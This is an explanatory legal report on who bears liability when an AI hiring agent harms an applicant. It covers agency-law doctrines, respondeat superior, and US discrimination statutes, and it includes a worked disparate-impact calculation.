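# Legal Liability for the Actions of AI Agents: Model Developers, Vendors, Deployers and Users

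## Who are the parties when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools with little human direction. Businesses use AI agents to answer customers, place orders, write code and screen job applicants. Some of what the agents do harms people, such as a customer who relies on a wrong price or an applicant who loses a job because of a faulty score. Liability law determines who must pay for the loss. Usually at least four parties could be liable: the company that built the underlying model, the company that sold the finished system, the organisation that put it to work and the person who gave it instructions.

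No single American statute determines which of them is liable. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a US law firm, describes the question as unsettled and expects courts to rely on older bodies of law, namely agency law (the rules on acting for somebody else), product liability and contract, along with any duties legislatures assign. Claimants have also sued software companies over hiring under discrimination statutes, most notably in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California against a firm that sells personnel software.

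Hiring also affects many people. In *AI didn't fix hiring. It built a bigger black hole*, Warnock (2026) cites one survey in which 87 percent of US hiring managers said they used AI somewhere in recruiting, and another in which 54 percent of job seekers had faced an AI-led interview. Both surveys come from companies that sell hiring or job-search products, so the figures are rough, but nobody disputes that the practice is common.

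### A post to fill

Suppose an insurance company needs a claims analyst. A recruiter gives a hiring agent the job title, salary, some preferences about experience and a Friday deadline for a shortlist. The insurer licenses the agent from a vendor, which built it on a language model that it rents from another company. Over three days, the agent searches profile databases, messages several hundred people and ranks those who reply alongside those who applied through the insurer's website. It interviews the highest-ranked candidates by text chat and sends the rest a rejection. The recruiter sees only the eight names on the shortlist. One candidate rejected without an interview is a 57-year-old woman who has spent twenty years in claims work. She believes her age counted against her, and she sues.

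Products on sale already come close to this. In Workday's *Meet Talent Acquisition Agent* (2026), a one-page brochure, a recruiter tells the software what candidates he needs, and it finds and grades them and books the interviews. HR Tech Feed's *Workable Launches Agentic AI Features* describes a rival product that searches more than 400 million profiles, messages and scores candidates, and advances the top matches by itself, handing over to a person when the task needs human judgment. The important difference is that the recruiter in Workday's brochure still decides who moves forward, whereas nobody at the insurer looks at a rejection before it goes out. Lawyers need a term for this difference. This section uses "decisional weight" to mean how far a system's output settles the outcome, from one input among several to an automatic rejection.

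### What each party controls, knows and earns

The model developer trains and releases the underlying model. It shapes the model's general behaviour and can attach conditions to its use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, sets extra requirements for high-risk uses, including employment, and a team at the company monitors for violations. The requirements include human oversight and telling people that they are dealing with AI. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* limits these requirements to consumer-facing outputs and exempts dealings between businesses. A rejection message doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the vendor sells to a business but a member of the public reads the message. The developer earns fees from the vendor and often knows nothing about the insurer or the vacancy.

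Few developers supply the models that AI agents run on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them ran on one of three model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini). The index covers general-purpose products, so it would exclude a tool built only for hiring, but there is little reason to think that hiring vendors use other models.

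The vendor turns the model into a product. It writes the standing instructions, connects the databases, designs the scoring and decides which safeguards are on by default. It is also best placed to notice a pattern across many employers. Vendors have traditionally sold subscriptions, but more are now charging by use, which means they earn more when their clients delegate more. Futurum Group's *Workday Rising 2025* reports that Workday has introduced "Flex Credits", which clients spend as they use AI services.

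The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own business, here the insurer. It decides whether to use a hiring agent, for which posts, and with how much human checking. A Workday administrator's guide describes a central hub where clients register, configure and monitor their AI agents, so a deployer of that kind of product has real control over it. The deployer buys such a product to make hiring cheaper. A Workday data sheet advertises a 44 percent fall in cost per hire and a 54 percent rise in recruiter capacity, though these are marketing figures.

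Neither the vendor nor the deployer sees the whole system. Staufer and colleagues make this point about HubSpot, whose software lets businesses build their own AI agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a client will use an agent, and the client cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Human approval is the default in HubSpot's product, but agents that start automatically can run without it. If something goes wrong, each company can point to a part of the system it did not control.

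The user is the person who instructs the system. A recruiter, for example, words the request and can usually stop the process or question the result, but mostly sees only what the software displays. The recruiter earns a salary and saves some time by using the system. Users don't have to be employees, so a consumer who asks an AI assistant to book flights is also a user.

The third party, here the job applicant, has no part in these arrangements and controls only her application. She has no contract with the model developer and may not know that a developer is involved. *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation by the British campaign group Privacy International, examined two recruitment platforms but could not establish how far one of them, Talenteria, relied on OpenAI's models and how far on its own. The applicant may not even know that software rejected her. Staufer and colleagues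 found no documented practice of disclosing AI use by default for 21 of the 30 products they studied, and sellers of business systems generally left disclosure to their clients.

### When one company holds several roles

These roles describe what a company does in a particular transaction, and large firms often hold more than one. In May 2026 Workday (2026) announced that Google's Gemini would become the default model in Sana, its assistant for personnel and finance work. Here Workday is the vendor and Google is the model developer. Google's parent, Alphabet, is also a Workday customer and plans to run a custom AI agent for its own Workday administrators, which would make it a deployer as well. Clients may replace Gemini with another model, in which case they make a choice the vendor would otherwise have made.

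A model developer can also become a vendor. OpenAI's *Expanding economic opportunity with AI* describes plans for a Jobs Platform to connect employers with workers. If OpenAI runs the platform on its own models, it will deal with employers directly, without a separate vendor. An employer that builds its own hiring agent on another company's model is both vendor and deployer.

A single role can also be split among several companies. LinkedIn is connecting its Hiring Assistant to hundreds of other companies' applicant-tracking systems, including Workday's and Greenhouse's, according to Business Today's *Recruiters may soon stop searching for candidates* (2026). An applicant might then send her résumé to one vendor's system while another vendor's software assesses it. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, adds two more kinds of party: the company that hosts the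 model and the suppliers of the tools that the software calls on.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists and lawyers mean different things by "agent". Computer scientists use the word for a kind of software, but they have no agreed definition. For their index, Staufer and colleagues required a system to make consequential decisions without constant input, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, use tools at least three times on its own), change things in the world instead of only conversing, and handle vague instructions. Workday's guide requires only that a system use a language model "to reason and take action".

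The standard account of legal agency is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a digest of American case law that courts widely treat as authoritative. In this account, a legal agent and a principal both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Lawyers and estate agents act for their clients in this way, and employees for their employers. Courts have detailed tests for when the relationship exists, and these matter because a principal is often liable for what its legal agent does.

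Software looks more like an AI agent the less anyone supervises it, but a person or firm is a legal agent only if the principal has a right of control. At the insurer, the software is plainly an AI agent, and the recruiter, as an employee, is a legal agent of the insurer. Whether the vendor is also a legal agent is a hard question, and the answer does not depend on whether the product is called an "agent".

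Even lawyers mix the senses of "agent." In its summary of *Mobley*, Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz first says that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its platform, then says that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent. These claims differ because a company can consent to act for a client and can pay a judgment, but whether software can be a legal agent at all is disputed.

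### Five terms for liability

Direct liability is liability for one's own conduct or breach of duty. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court imposed something like it on Google in June 2026. The court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they were an expression of the company's own business.

Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, based on one's relationship to the wrongdoer rather than one's own fault. For example, a haulage firm is liable when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, even if the firm trained and supervised the driver properly.

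Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless party owed a duty, as when a shop leaves a wet floor unmarked and a customer falls. Employers can be negligent in how they choose and supervise the people who work for them. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) apply this idea to AI agents, arguing that a business may be directly liable for its own carelessness if it picks an agent without checking how it works or leaves it unsupervised.

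Strict liability does not depend on how careful the defendant was. A bottler pays for the injury when a flawed bottle explodes, however good its inspections were. Gabison and Xian note that American courts usually treat product liability as strict, but that in design cases judges often compare the product with safer alternatives, which makes the inquiry much like one for negligence.

These terms mark two separate distinctions and can combine. "Direct" and "vicarious" concern whose conduct a defendant is liable for, and "negligence" and "strict liability" concern whether liability requires carelessness. In the haulage case, the driver must have been negligent, but the firm need not have been.

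Under joint and several liability, the claimant may recover the whole sum from any one of the liable parties. If two firms owe her $100,000 and one is bankrupt, the other pays all of it. The firm that paid may then claim contribution, meaning a share of the money, from the other. Many US states have limited joint and several liability, so a claimant can recover less than she is owed when a defendant is bankrupt.

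The applicant has to bring the claim against a person or a company, because the hiring agent itself cannot be the defendant. It owns nothing, and as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz points out, it cannot pay damages or appear in court. Nor would a judgment against it make anyone more careful. Cheong and colleagues stress this point, since liability makes people careful by putting their money, reputation and freedom at risk, and software has none of these to lose.

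### What the applicant would have to find out

The applicant needs evidence to choose the right company to sue, and she starts with almost none. Cheong and colleagues observe that the same harmful output might come from inadequate testing, a risk that someone knowingly took or a deliberate trade-off, and that outsiders can rarely tell which without internal records. In an American court she can demand those records through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, but generally only after her complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. She therefore has to frame her claim before she knows most of the following.

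- **Model developer:** Which model, and which version, processed her application? Did the developer know that the model treated signs of age differently? What did its terms say about hiring, and did it enforce them?
- **Vendor:** What instructions and scoring criteria did it write? Did it compare results by age, and what did it do with the answer? Did it merely license the software, or did it run part of the insurer's hiring?
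- **Insurer:** Who allowed rejections to go out without review? Did the insurer set a cut-off score, ask for test results or monitor who was getting through? What does its contract with the vendor say about lawsuits?
- **Recruiter:** What exactly did the request say? "Five years' experience" and "no more than five years' experience" are very different instructions. Did the recruiter open her file, or have any way to?

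She also needs to know how applicants of other ages fared, and what the software recorded when it rejected her. Running her résumé through the system again may not help. Privacy International sent ten identical CVs to ten identical job listings on each platform and got inconsistent scores. On Talenteria, the scores varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. If nobody kept the log from the day she applied, it may be impossible to find out why she was rejected.

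## When does agency law make one party answer for another?

The insurer could have hired a recruiting firm staffed by people to find its claims analyst. Businesses have used such firms for decades, and courts have a developed body of law on who is liable when one does something wrong. Claimants now want judges to apply that law to companies that sell hiring software, so this section first covers the rules for people and firms.

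The fullest statement of those rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It binds a court only if that court adopts it, and some states depart from it.

### Assent, another's behalf and control

Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when both parties assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control.

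Assent can be very informal. UVA Law's *Mock Class* teaches the elements of agency through a 1930s Idaho case. A teacher, Miss Doty, lent her car to a football coach for a trip to a game, on condition that he drove it himself. The car crashed and a player was hurt. The Idaho Supreme Court upheld a verdict that the coach was her legal agent, though a dissenting judge saw only a loan. The parties also cannot avoid agency by denying it in their contract if the elements are present in fact.

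A legal agent stands in for the principal in dealings with other people, which is more than being useful to the principal. As the Tenth Circuit observed in *Alfaro-Huitron v. Cervantes Agribusiness* (2020), a case about farm labour, "Anyone who provides services or goods is expected to benefit us." A firm that sells an insurer a list of qualified analysts is providing a service, but it would be acting in the insurer's place if it told an analyst "you have the job."

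The third element, control, is the principal's right to direct the legal agent, whether or not the principal uses it. The principal may give instructions only at the start, but keeps the power to give new ones and to end the arrangement. The legal agent must obey lawful instructions and owes the principal loyalty. For example, a recruiting firm that acts as legal agent for two insurers in the same transaction would have to tell each about the other.

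### Binding the principal to a bargain

A legal agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said or done. If the insurer tells the recruiting firm to offer the job at $80,000, the firm can commit the insurer to that salary. It can usually do so even if the candidate doesn't know which company is hiring.

Apparent authority depends on what the outsider reasonably believes. Suppose the insurer privately tells the firm to offer no more than $80,000, but tells candidates that the firm handles all offers. A candidate who accepts $85,000 can probably hold the insurer to that offer. Section 2.03 requires her belief to be "traceable to the principal's manifestations", so the firm cannot create apparent authority just by exaggerating its own powers. Apparent authority can also continue after the relationship ends. If the insurer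 dismisses the firm and tells nobody, candidates may still be entitled to rely on the firm's promises.

Under a related rule, estoppel, a supposed principal can sometimes be liable even if it gave no sign of approval. If a company learns that an impostor is recruiting in its name and takes no reasonable steps to warn people, it may be liable to applicants who justifiably believe the impostor and lose money as a result.

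Ratification is approval after the event. If the firm offers $85,000 without authority and the insurer, knowing this, puts the new analyst to work at that salary, the insurer has ratified the offer. But a company cannot ratify the act of a complete outsider. The American Law Institute summarises a Ninth Circuit case in which a marketing firm sent unlawful text-message advertisements and the claimant argued that five other companies had ratified them. The argument failed because the sender was not a legal agent of those companies.

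### Three grounds for liability in tort

Contract claims usually depend on authority. In claims for torts, which are civil wrongs such as careless driving or fraud, lawyers often treat three separate grounds of liability as one.

Under section 7.01 of the Restatement, a legal agent is liable for its own torts. A lorry driver who hits a cyclist can't defend himself by saying that he was making deliveries for someone else, though claimants tend to overlook him because his employer has more money. The rule applies to companies as well as individuals, so a recruiting firm that defrauds an applicant is liable to her even if it was acting for the insurer throughout.

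Section 7.07 makes an employer vicariously liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the superior make answer".

Section 7.05 covers the principal's own carelessness in choosing, training, supervising or keeping a legal agent. Open Casebook gives the example of someone who hires a pizza deliverer knowing that he likes to drive blindfolded. Liability under this section is direct, so the claimant has to show what the principal did wrong.

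Claimants have brought similar claims over independent contractors. In *Alonzo v. Menholt*, a Minnesota Supreme Court case, a farm hired another business to haul its sugar beets and did not check the driver, who had a suspended licence and drunk-driving convictions. After a crash, the injured man and his wife sued the farm for choosing its contractor carelessly. The farm argued that Minnesota did not recognise such a claim, but the trial court held that it did.

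A principal is also liable for a tort that it authorised, and sometimes for one that a legal agent commits with apparent authority. Typically, the agent lies to a customer who has good reason to think the agent is speaking for the principal.

### How much control makes an employee?

The definitions of a legal agent and an employee both require control, but the standard for an employee is stricter. Under section 7.07, an employee is a legal agent whose principal has the right to control "the manner and means" of the work. The trial judge in *Alfaro-Huitron* confused the two standards.

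In 2011 the defendant, a New Mexico farming business called Cervantes, signed a one-page agreement with a labour contractor, WKI, for fifteen workers a day over the winter. Cervantes wanted workers from abroad, but visa rules required WKI to offer the jobs to American workers first, at $9.71 an hour. Many applied. WKI hired workers, then cancelled the programme, telling the government that drought had left no work. Another farmer in the scheme dismissed this explanation as nonsense. Cervantes got its chillies picked through its usual contractor, whose workers earned the state minimum wage of $7.50 an hour. Nine of the workers WKI had hired sued Cervantes for breaking the contracts WKI had made with them.

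The trial judge threw out the claim because Cervantes had told WKI what result it wanted and left the method to WKI. The Tenth Circuit held that the judge had wrongly applied the test for an employee. The workers only had to show that WKI was a legal agent with authority to hire them, and for that "a minimal level of control may suffice". Cervantes had specified the kind of workers, their number and the dates. WKI's president also testified that he would have recruited wherever a farm told him to and replaced anyone the farm did not want. The court sent the case back because a jury could find agency on this evidence. For the same reason, it revived a claim under a federal statute protecting farm workers.

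The judges saw no reason to treat staffing firms in general as legal agents of their clients. A contractor might "merely have a pool of workers from whom the employer can select", without authority to do the employer's hiring.

The same court again distinguished legal agents from employees in a discrimination case (HR Dive, 2022). A district manager for Farmers Insurance had allegedly made a racist remark about a Hispanic man whose contract the company ended. The manager was an independent contractor, but the court treated him as the company's legal agent. It reversed a ruling that the remark was inadmissible hearsay and held that a jury should hear the case.

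Other courts are less careful with the distinction. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction last updated in July 2026, defines any agent as someone subject to another's control, or right to control, over "the manner and means of performing the services". That is close to the Restatement's test for an employee. Model instructions are not binding law, but the difference could matter in *Mobley v. Workday*, which is in a federal court within the Ninth Circuit. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the difference disappears once courts look at an employer's right to control and disregard how rarely the employer uses it.

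### Contractors and subagents

An independent contractor runs its own business and decides how to do the work. Some independent contractors, such as a lawyer negotiating a settlement, are legal agents, and others, such as a builder mending a roof, are not. In either case the client is generally not liable under respondeat superior, because the contractor is not an employee.

This gives companies a reason to outsource risky work. Van Loo (2020) argues in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* that respondeat superior remains an active doctrine in an economy full of subsidiaries and contractors, and that the common view that outsourcing avoids liability is incomplete.

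Non-delegable duties, covered by section 7.06, are a long-standing limit on outsourcing. A company with such a duty can delegate the work but remains liable for how it is done. For example, a shop that invites the public in may be liable when a contractor repairs its escalator badly and a customer falls, even if the contractor was reputable and was not the shop's legal agent. Courts and legislatures decide which duties are non-delegable, often because they want the public to be able to rely on one responsible party. A claimant therefore has to find authority that the particular duty is non-delegable.

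Contractors also delegate work. If the recruiting firm asks a freelance interviewer to do part of the job it agreed to do for the insurer, the freelancer may be a subagent. Under section 3.15, a subagent is a legal agent of both the firm that appointed it and the original principal, here the insurer, and the firm is responsible to the insurer for what the subagent does. The firm needs actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent. A supplier such as the firm's telephone company is not a subagent, because it has not agreed to do any recruiting.

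### Detours and frolics

An employee can break the employer's rules and still act within the scope of employment. Section 7.07 covers assigned work and any other conduct under the employer's control. An act falls outside the scope when it is part of an "independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A recruiter who asks applicants a question that his employer has banned is still recruiting, so the employer is liable if asking it is a tort.

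Lawyers call a small departure from the job a detour and a complete one a frolic. A delivery driver who goes three streets out of his way for a sandwich is on a detour, and his employer is liable if he hits someone. If he takes the van to the coast to see a friend, he is on a frolic and the employer is probably not liable. Juries usually decide which it was, because the difference is one of degree. Justia's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment* (2003), a California jury instruction, treats scope of employment as ordinarily a question of fact, and the state has a separate instruction on "substantial deviation".

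An employee's purpose matters even if he never leaves the workplace. In a case about an assault by a Pizza Hut employee, the South Dakota Supreme Court repeated the rule that an employer is not liable when an employee acts solely in his own interest. The claimant conceded that she could not win under the usual test.

Most American courts look at motive in this way, but the test gives harsh results when an employee abuses power that the job gave him. McLoud (2026), in *An Extension of the Law of Torts or Not?*, describes several states that have moved away from it in sexual assault cases. In Nevada, a Las Vegas hotel worker used his keycard to enter a guest's room and assault her. The hotel had suspended him over allegations that he harassed and threatened a supervisor, then returned his keycard and put him on a shift with little supervision. Nevada's highest court held that a jury could find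 the assault foreseeable, and so hold the hotel vicariously liable, even though he was plainly not trying to serve his employer. The same facts would also support a claim that the hotel supervised him carelessly.

In 2025, the American Law Institute's members approved *Torts*, a newer Restatement volume that includes a special rule on vicarious liability for sexual assault. Some courts use older tests. In *Trump v. Carroll*, for example, the D.C. Court of Appeals kept the framework of the previous Restatement of Agency, from 1958, under which judges also consider whether the employee was doing the kind of work he was hired for, at roughly the authorised time and place.

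### A recruiting firm in place of the software

Suppose the insurer hires a recruiting firm to fill the claims analyst's post. The contract allows the firm to interview applicants, reject unsuitable ones and offer the job on terms that the insurer sets. The insurer tells the firm that the post will last one year. A consultant employed by the firm, who earns commission, tells the 57-year-old applicant that it is permanent. She leaves a secure job to take it, is out of work a year later, and sues for misrepresentation.

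| Ground | Who could be liable | What she would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A legal agent's own tort | The consultant | He misled her dishonestly or carelessly, and she reasonably relied on him |
| Respondeat superior | The recruiting firm | He was its employee and was doing its work |
| Respondeat superior | Probably not the insurer | The insurer had the right to control how the firm and its consultants worked |
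| Actual authority | Not the insurer, on these facts | The insurer led the firm to believe it should call the post permanent |
| Apparent authority | The insurer | The insurer's own words or conduct led her to believe the consultant spoke for it |
| Careless selection or supervision | The firm, the insurer or both | Each defendant she blames ignored a warning, such as earlier complaints |

The insurer's liability depends heavily on what it told applicants. If its website directed all questions about the job to the recruiting firm, the applicant had good reason to trust the consultant's answer, and the insurer may have to pay for a lie it neither wanted nor knew about. Without such a statement, her best claim is against the firm.

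The result would be different if the consultant had knocked down a cyclist while driving between interviews. The recruiting firm would be liable as his employer, but the insurer almost certainly would not. The cyclist would not have relied on anything the insurer had said, and the insurer had no right to tell the consultant how to drive.

If the consultant had rejected the applicant because of her age, the common law would offer her very little help, because it traditionally let employers reject applicants for almost any reason. She would need to rely on a statute. The federal age-discrimination statute and Title VII, which covers race, sex and religion, both define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.

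### Why an innocent employer should pay

Respondeat superior makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer did everything reasonable to prevent it. Courts and scholars have offered three main justifications for this.

One reason to hold employers liable for their employees' torts is deterrence. An employer that pays for every tort by its staff has reason to hire better people, train them and design the work to reduce accidents. It would have less reason to do so if it were liable only for its own carelessness, because a court may never learn that a delivery schedule was too tight or that a bonus rewarded haste. The objection is that an employer can deter only what it can influence. Once it has taken every worthwhile precaution, further liability raises its costs without preventing anything, and employees who expect the company to pay may be less careful themselves.

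Another reason for holding employers liable is that they can spread losses. A recruiter who ruins somebody's career probably cannot pay for it. His employer can insure against the loss and pass the premium on to customers through slightly higher prices. McLoud adds that under vicarious liability the victim doesn't have to identify exactly what the company did wrong. But ability to pay would justify holding any wealthy or well-insured defendant liable, even one with no connection to the harm, so it cannot explain why the employer in particular should be. The argument is also weak for small employers, since some have little more money than their staff.

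The third argument is that a business should bear the risks of its own activities because it takes the profits. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, bases a general account of agency on the similar idea that principals gain by acting through other people and should bear the costs of doing so. This argument probably explains the existing rules best, including why an employer is not liable when a driver goes on a frolic. But it is hard to decide which risks belong to the business. McLoud cites two courts that disagreed about schools whose employees sexually abused pupils. A Minnesota court pointed to expert evidence that the danger is well known in youth education, while Iowa's highest court held that such abuse is not a normal risk of educating children and that the school district should not have to bear it.

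## Whom do discrimination statutes reach when hiring is outsourced?

Applicants who suffer discrimination can rely on three main federal statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 or over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) covers disability. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces all three, and applicants can also sue. Congress wrote these statutes with employers, unions and job agencies in mind, so a claimant who wants to sue a software vendor has to show that the vendor falls into one of the existing categories.

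### Employers, employment agencies and "any agent"

*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* defines an employer as a person or company with at least fifteen employees "and any agent of such a person". The ADEA sets the threshold at twenty employees and also includes "any agent". Chang notes a parallel provision in the ADA.

Title VII separately covers employment agencies, meaning anyone who regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer" or to find jobs for workers. A conventional recruiting firm plainly qualifies. An agency may not refuse to refer someone for a job because of a protected characteristic.

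A software vendor might also qualify as an employment agency, depending on how the applicant found the job. The insurer's hiring agent searched databases and messaged people who had never applied, which looks a lot like procuring employees. But if the 57-year-old applicant found the advertisement herself and applied through the insurer's website, the software only sorted her application. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, reports that the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* refused to treat Workday as an employment agency for that reason. Claimants in her position therefore have to rely on the statutory words "any agent".

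### Suing the agent itself

Read literally, the definition makes it unlawful for an employer's agent to refuse to hire someone because of her sex. A vendor acting as the insurer's legal agent would then be directly liable for its own discrimination, whether or not the insurer is also vicariously liable.

As Chang points out, an applicant suing the vendor therefore needs to show only that the vendor meets the Restatement's test for a legal agent, not its stricter test for an employee.

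Under the literal reading of "any agent," the insurer's recruiter is also an agent and could personally owe an applicant years of lost wages. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit ruled out claims against individual supervisors under Title VII and the ADEA. Because Congress had exempted small firms to spare them the cost of litigation, the court found it inconceivable that Congress had meant to make individual employees liable. It read "any agent" as incorporating respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes employers liable for their agents' acts. If that is all the phrase does, it gives applicants no claim against a vendor.

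Other courts have held outside organisations to the duties of an employer. Chang relies mainly on four cases:

- ***City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978).** The department made women pay more than men into its pension plan because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held this unlawful and added in a footnote that an employer cannot escape Title VII by delegating a discriminatory programme to a corporate shell, since the statute covers "any agent".
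- ***Spirt v. Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association* (1982).** A professor challenged the pension company that served her university, because it paid women smaller monthly pensions. The Second Circuit treated the company as an employer under Title VII, since the university had handed its retirement benefits over to it.
- ***Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984).** The Eleventh Circuit held that a personnel board was the city's agent because it carried out functions that employers traditionally perform.
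- ***Carparts Distribution Center v. Automotive Wholesaler's Association* (1994).** A trade association's health plan capped benefits for AIDS. The First Circuit revived an ADA claim against the association and its plan, which might count as an employer if they controlled an important part of someone's employment or acted for his employer.

These cases give claimants only limited help. Only *Williams* concerned decisions about who gets or keeps a job, and the defendant there was a public body. None of the defendants sold software that thousands of unrelated employers could configure for themselves. The Second Circuit has also limited *Spirt* to cases where an employer delegates a core duty, although choosing staff seems to be one.

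Still, the delegation cases are probably a better guide to vendors than *Miller*. The Ninth Circuit wanted to protect individuals and very small businesses, and a large software company is neither. The judge in *Mobley* distinguished *Miller* and followed *Williams*, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question. A vendor with four employees would be a harder case. The statute's text applies the fifteen-employee threshold to the employer, not its agent, but suing such a small firm would impose the burden that worried the judges in *Miller*.

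### California's broader definition

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) also counts an employer's agent as an employer, and the state's highest court has applied that definition to businesses acting as agents. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), two applicants had job offers that depended on a medical screening. The screening company asked whether they had ever had cancer, HIV, mental illness or menstrual problems. Kristina Raines declined to give the date of her last period and lost the offer.

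The California Supreme Court held that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable as an agent when it carries out FEHA-regulated activities on an employer's behalf. The court distinguished its earlier decisions protecting individual supervisors. It expressly left open how much the employer's control over the agent matters, which is likely to be the main dispute in a case about software.

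California's new rules on automated decisions took effect in October 2025. Chang reports that they define an agent as a person acting for an employer "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system. Screening applicants is one such function. The rules also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, and they make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim. An applicant in California would therefore have a better chance of finding out what the software did with her application.

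A federal judge, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers all used similar wording, which Chang treats as strong evidence for vendor liability. But the three were hardly independent, since the judge relied on *Williams*, the regulators used very similar language after her ruling, and Mobley's lawyers had every reason to write a complaint that matched it. California's rules also interpret a state statute, so they cannot settle what "agent" means in Title VII.

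### The three steps of disparate impact

Outsiders can rarely prove that anyone meant a hiring system to discriminate, so most claims depend on disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). For certain jobs, the company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black candidates disproportionately, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court held that they violated Title VII even if the company did not intend to discriminate.

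Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. Under section 703(k) in the EEOC's copy, a case has up to three steps:

1. The claimant must prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. If she can show that parts of the process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related for the post and "consistent with business necessity".
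3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proposing an alternative with less impact that would serve the employer equally well, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

The exception in step 1 could help applicants when an AI agent searches, interviews and ranks in one continuous run and nobody can tell which part produced the gap. Software might also make step 3 easier, because an expert could rescore the same applicants under different criteria. The expert would need access to the system and the old applications, which the claimant gets only through discovery.

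An employer cannot defend a discriminatory step in its selection process by pointing to a balanced final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), state employees had to pass a written test to be considered for permanent promotion to supervisor. About 54 percent of Black candidates passed, against almost 80 percent of white candidates. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 13.5 percent of the white ones, and argued that the overall result was fair. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, 5–4, because Title VII protects individuals and the candidates who failed the test were excluded from further consideration. On the same reasoning, a woman whom the software rejects could sue even if half the names on the insurer's shortlist were women.

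### A worked example

Suppose that 600 men and 400 women apply to the insurer over a year, and the software advances 180 of the men and 80 of the women. The selection rate is 30 percent for men and 20 percent for women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain a rule of thumb for such figures. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate would have to be 24 percent to reach four fifths, which means advancing 96 women instead of 80.

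A significance test asks how easily chance could have produced the gap. Across both groups, the software advanced 260 of 1,000 applicants, or 26 percent. If sex made no difference, the standard error of the gap between the two rates would be:

√(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.028

The actual gap is 0.10, about 3.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten thousand. In the 1970s the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations is suspect, and lower courts still use this as a guide.

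The two measures can give conflicting results. If the software had advanced 18 of 60 men and 8 of 40 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. If a vendor's records instead covered 60,000 men and 40,000 women, with selection rates of 30 and 28 percent, the ratio would be 0.93, above four fifths, yet the gap would be almost seven standard errors. A vendor with many clients will often have enough data to make even small gaps statistically significant, and a court then has to decide whether the gap is large enough to matter.

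A ratio below four fifths does not prove that the employer broke the law, because it does not identify which practice caused the gap, and the employer may be able to justify that practice. An employer with a ratio above four fifths may still be liable, since smaller differences can matter under the Guidelines. The result also depends on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates. The software rejected 70 percent of the men and 80 percent of the women, so the ratio is 0.67 for selection rates but 0.875 for rejection rates.

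The vendor also cannot fix the problem by lowering the pass mark for women, because Section 703(l) of Title VII bans "different cutoff scores" based on sex or race in employment tests. The vendor would have to find criteria that work better for everyone.

### Age and disability

The woman in the insurer example alleges age discrimination, and an ADEA claim is harder to win because the statute gives employers a more generous defence. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the ADEA in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but section 4(f) of the *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967*, as published by the EEOC, permits a practice "based on reasonable factors other than age". The employer has to prove that its factor was reasonable, but it need not show business necessity or adopt a less harmful alternative.

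She may be unable to bring a disparate-impact claim under the ADEA at all, depending on where the insurer is. Title VII's ban on practices that limit opportunities refers to "employees or applicants for employment", while the matching clause of the ADEA refers only to employees. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have therefore held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. If the insurer is in Chicago or Atlanta, she would have to prove intentional discrimination or rely on state law. The trial judge in *Mobley*, in California, has allowed applicants to bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA.

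| Statute | Smallest employer covered | Defence to a disparate-impact claim |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | 15 employees | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
| ADEA | 20 employees | The practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age |
| ADA | 15 employees | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem |

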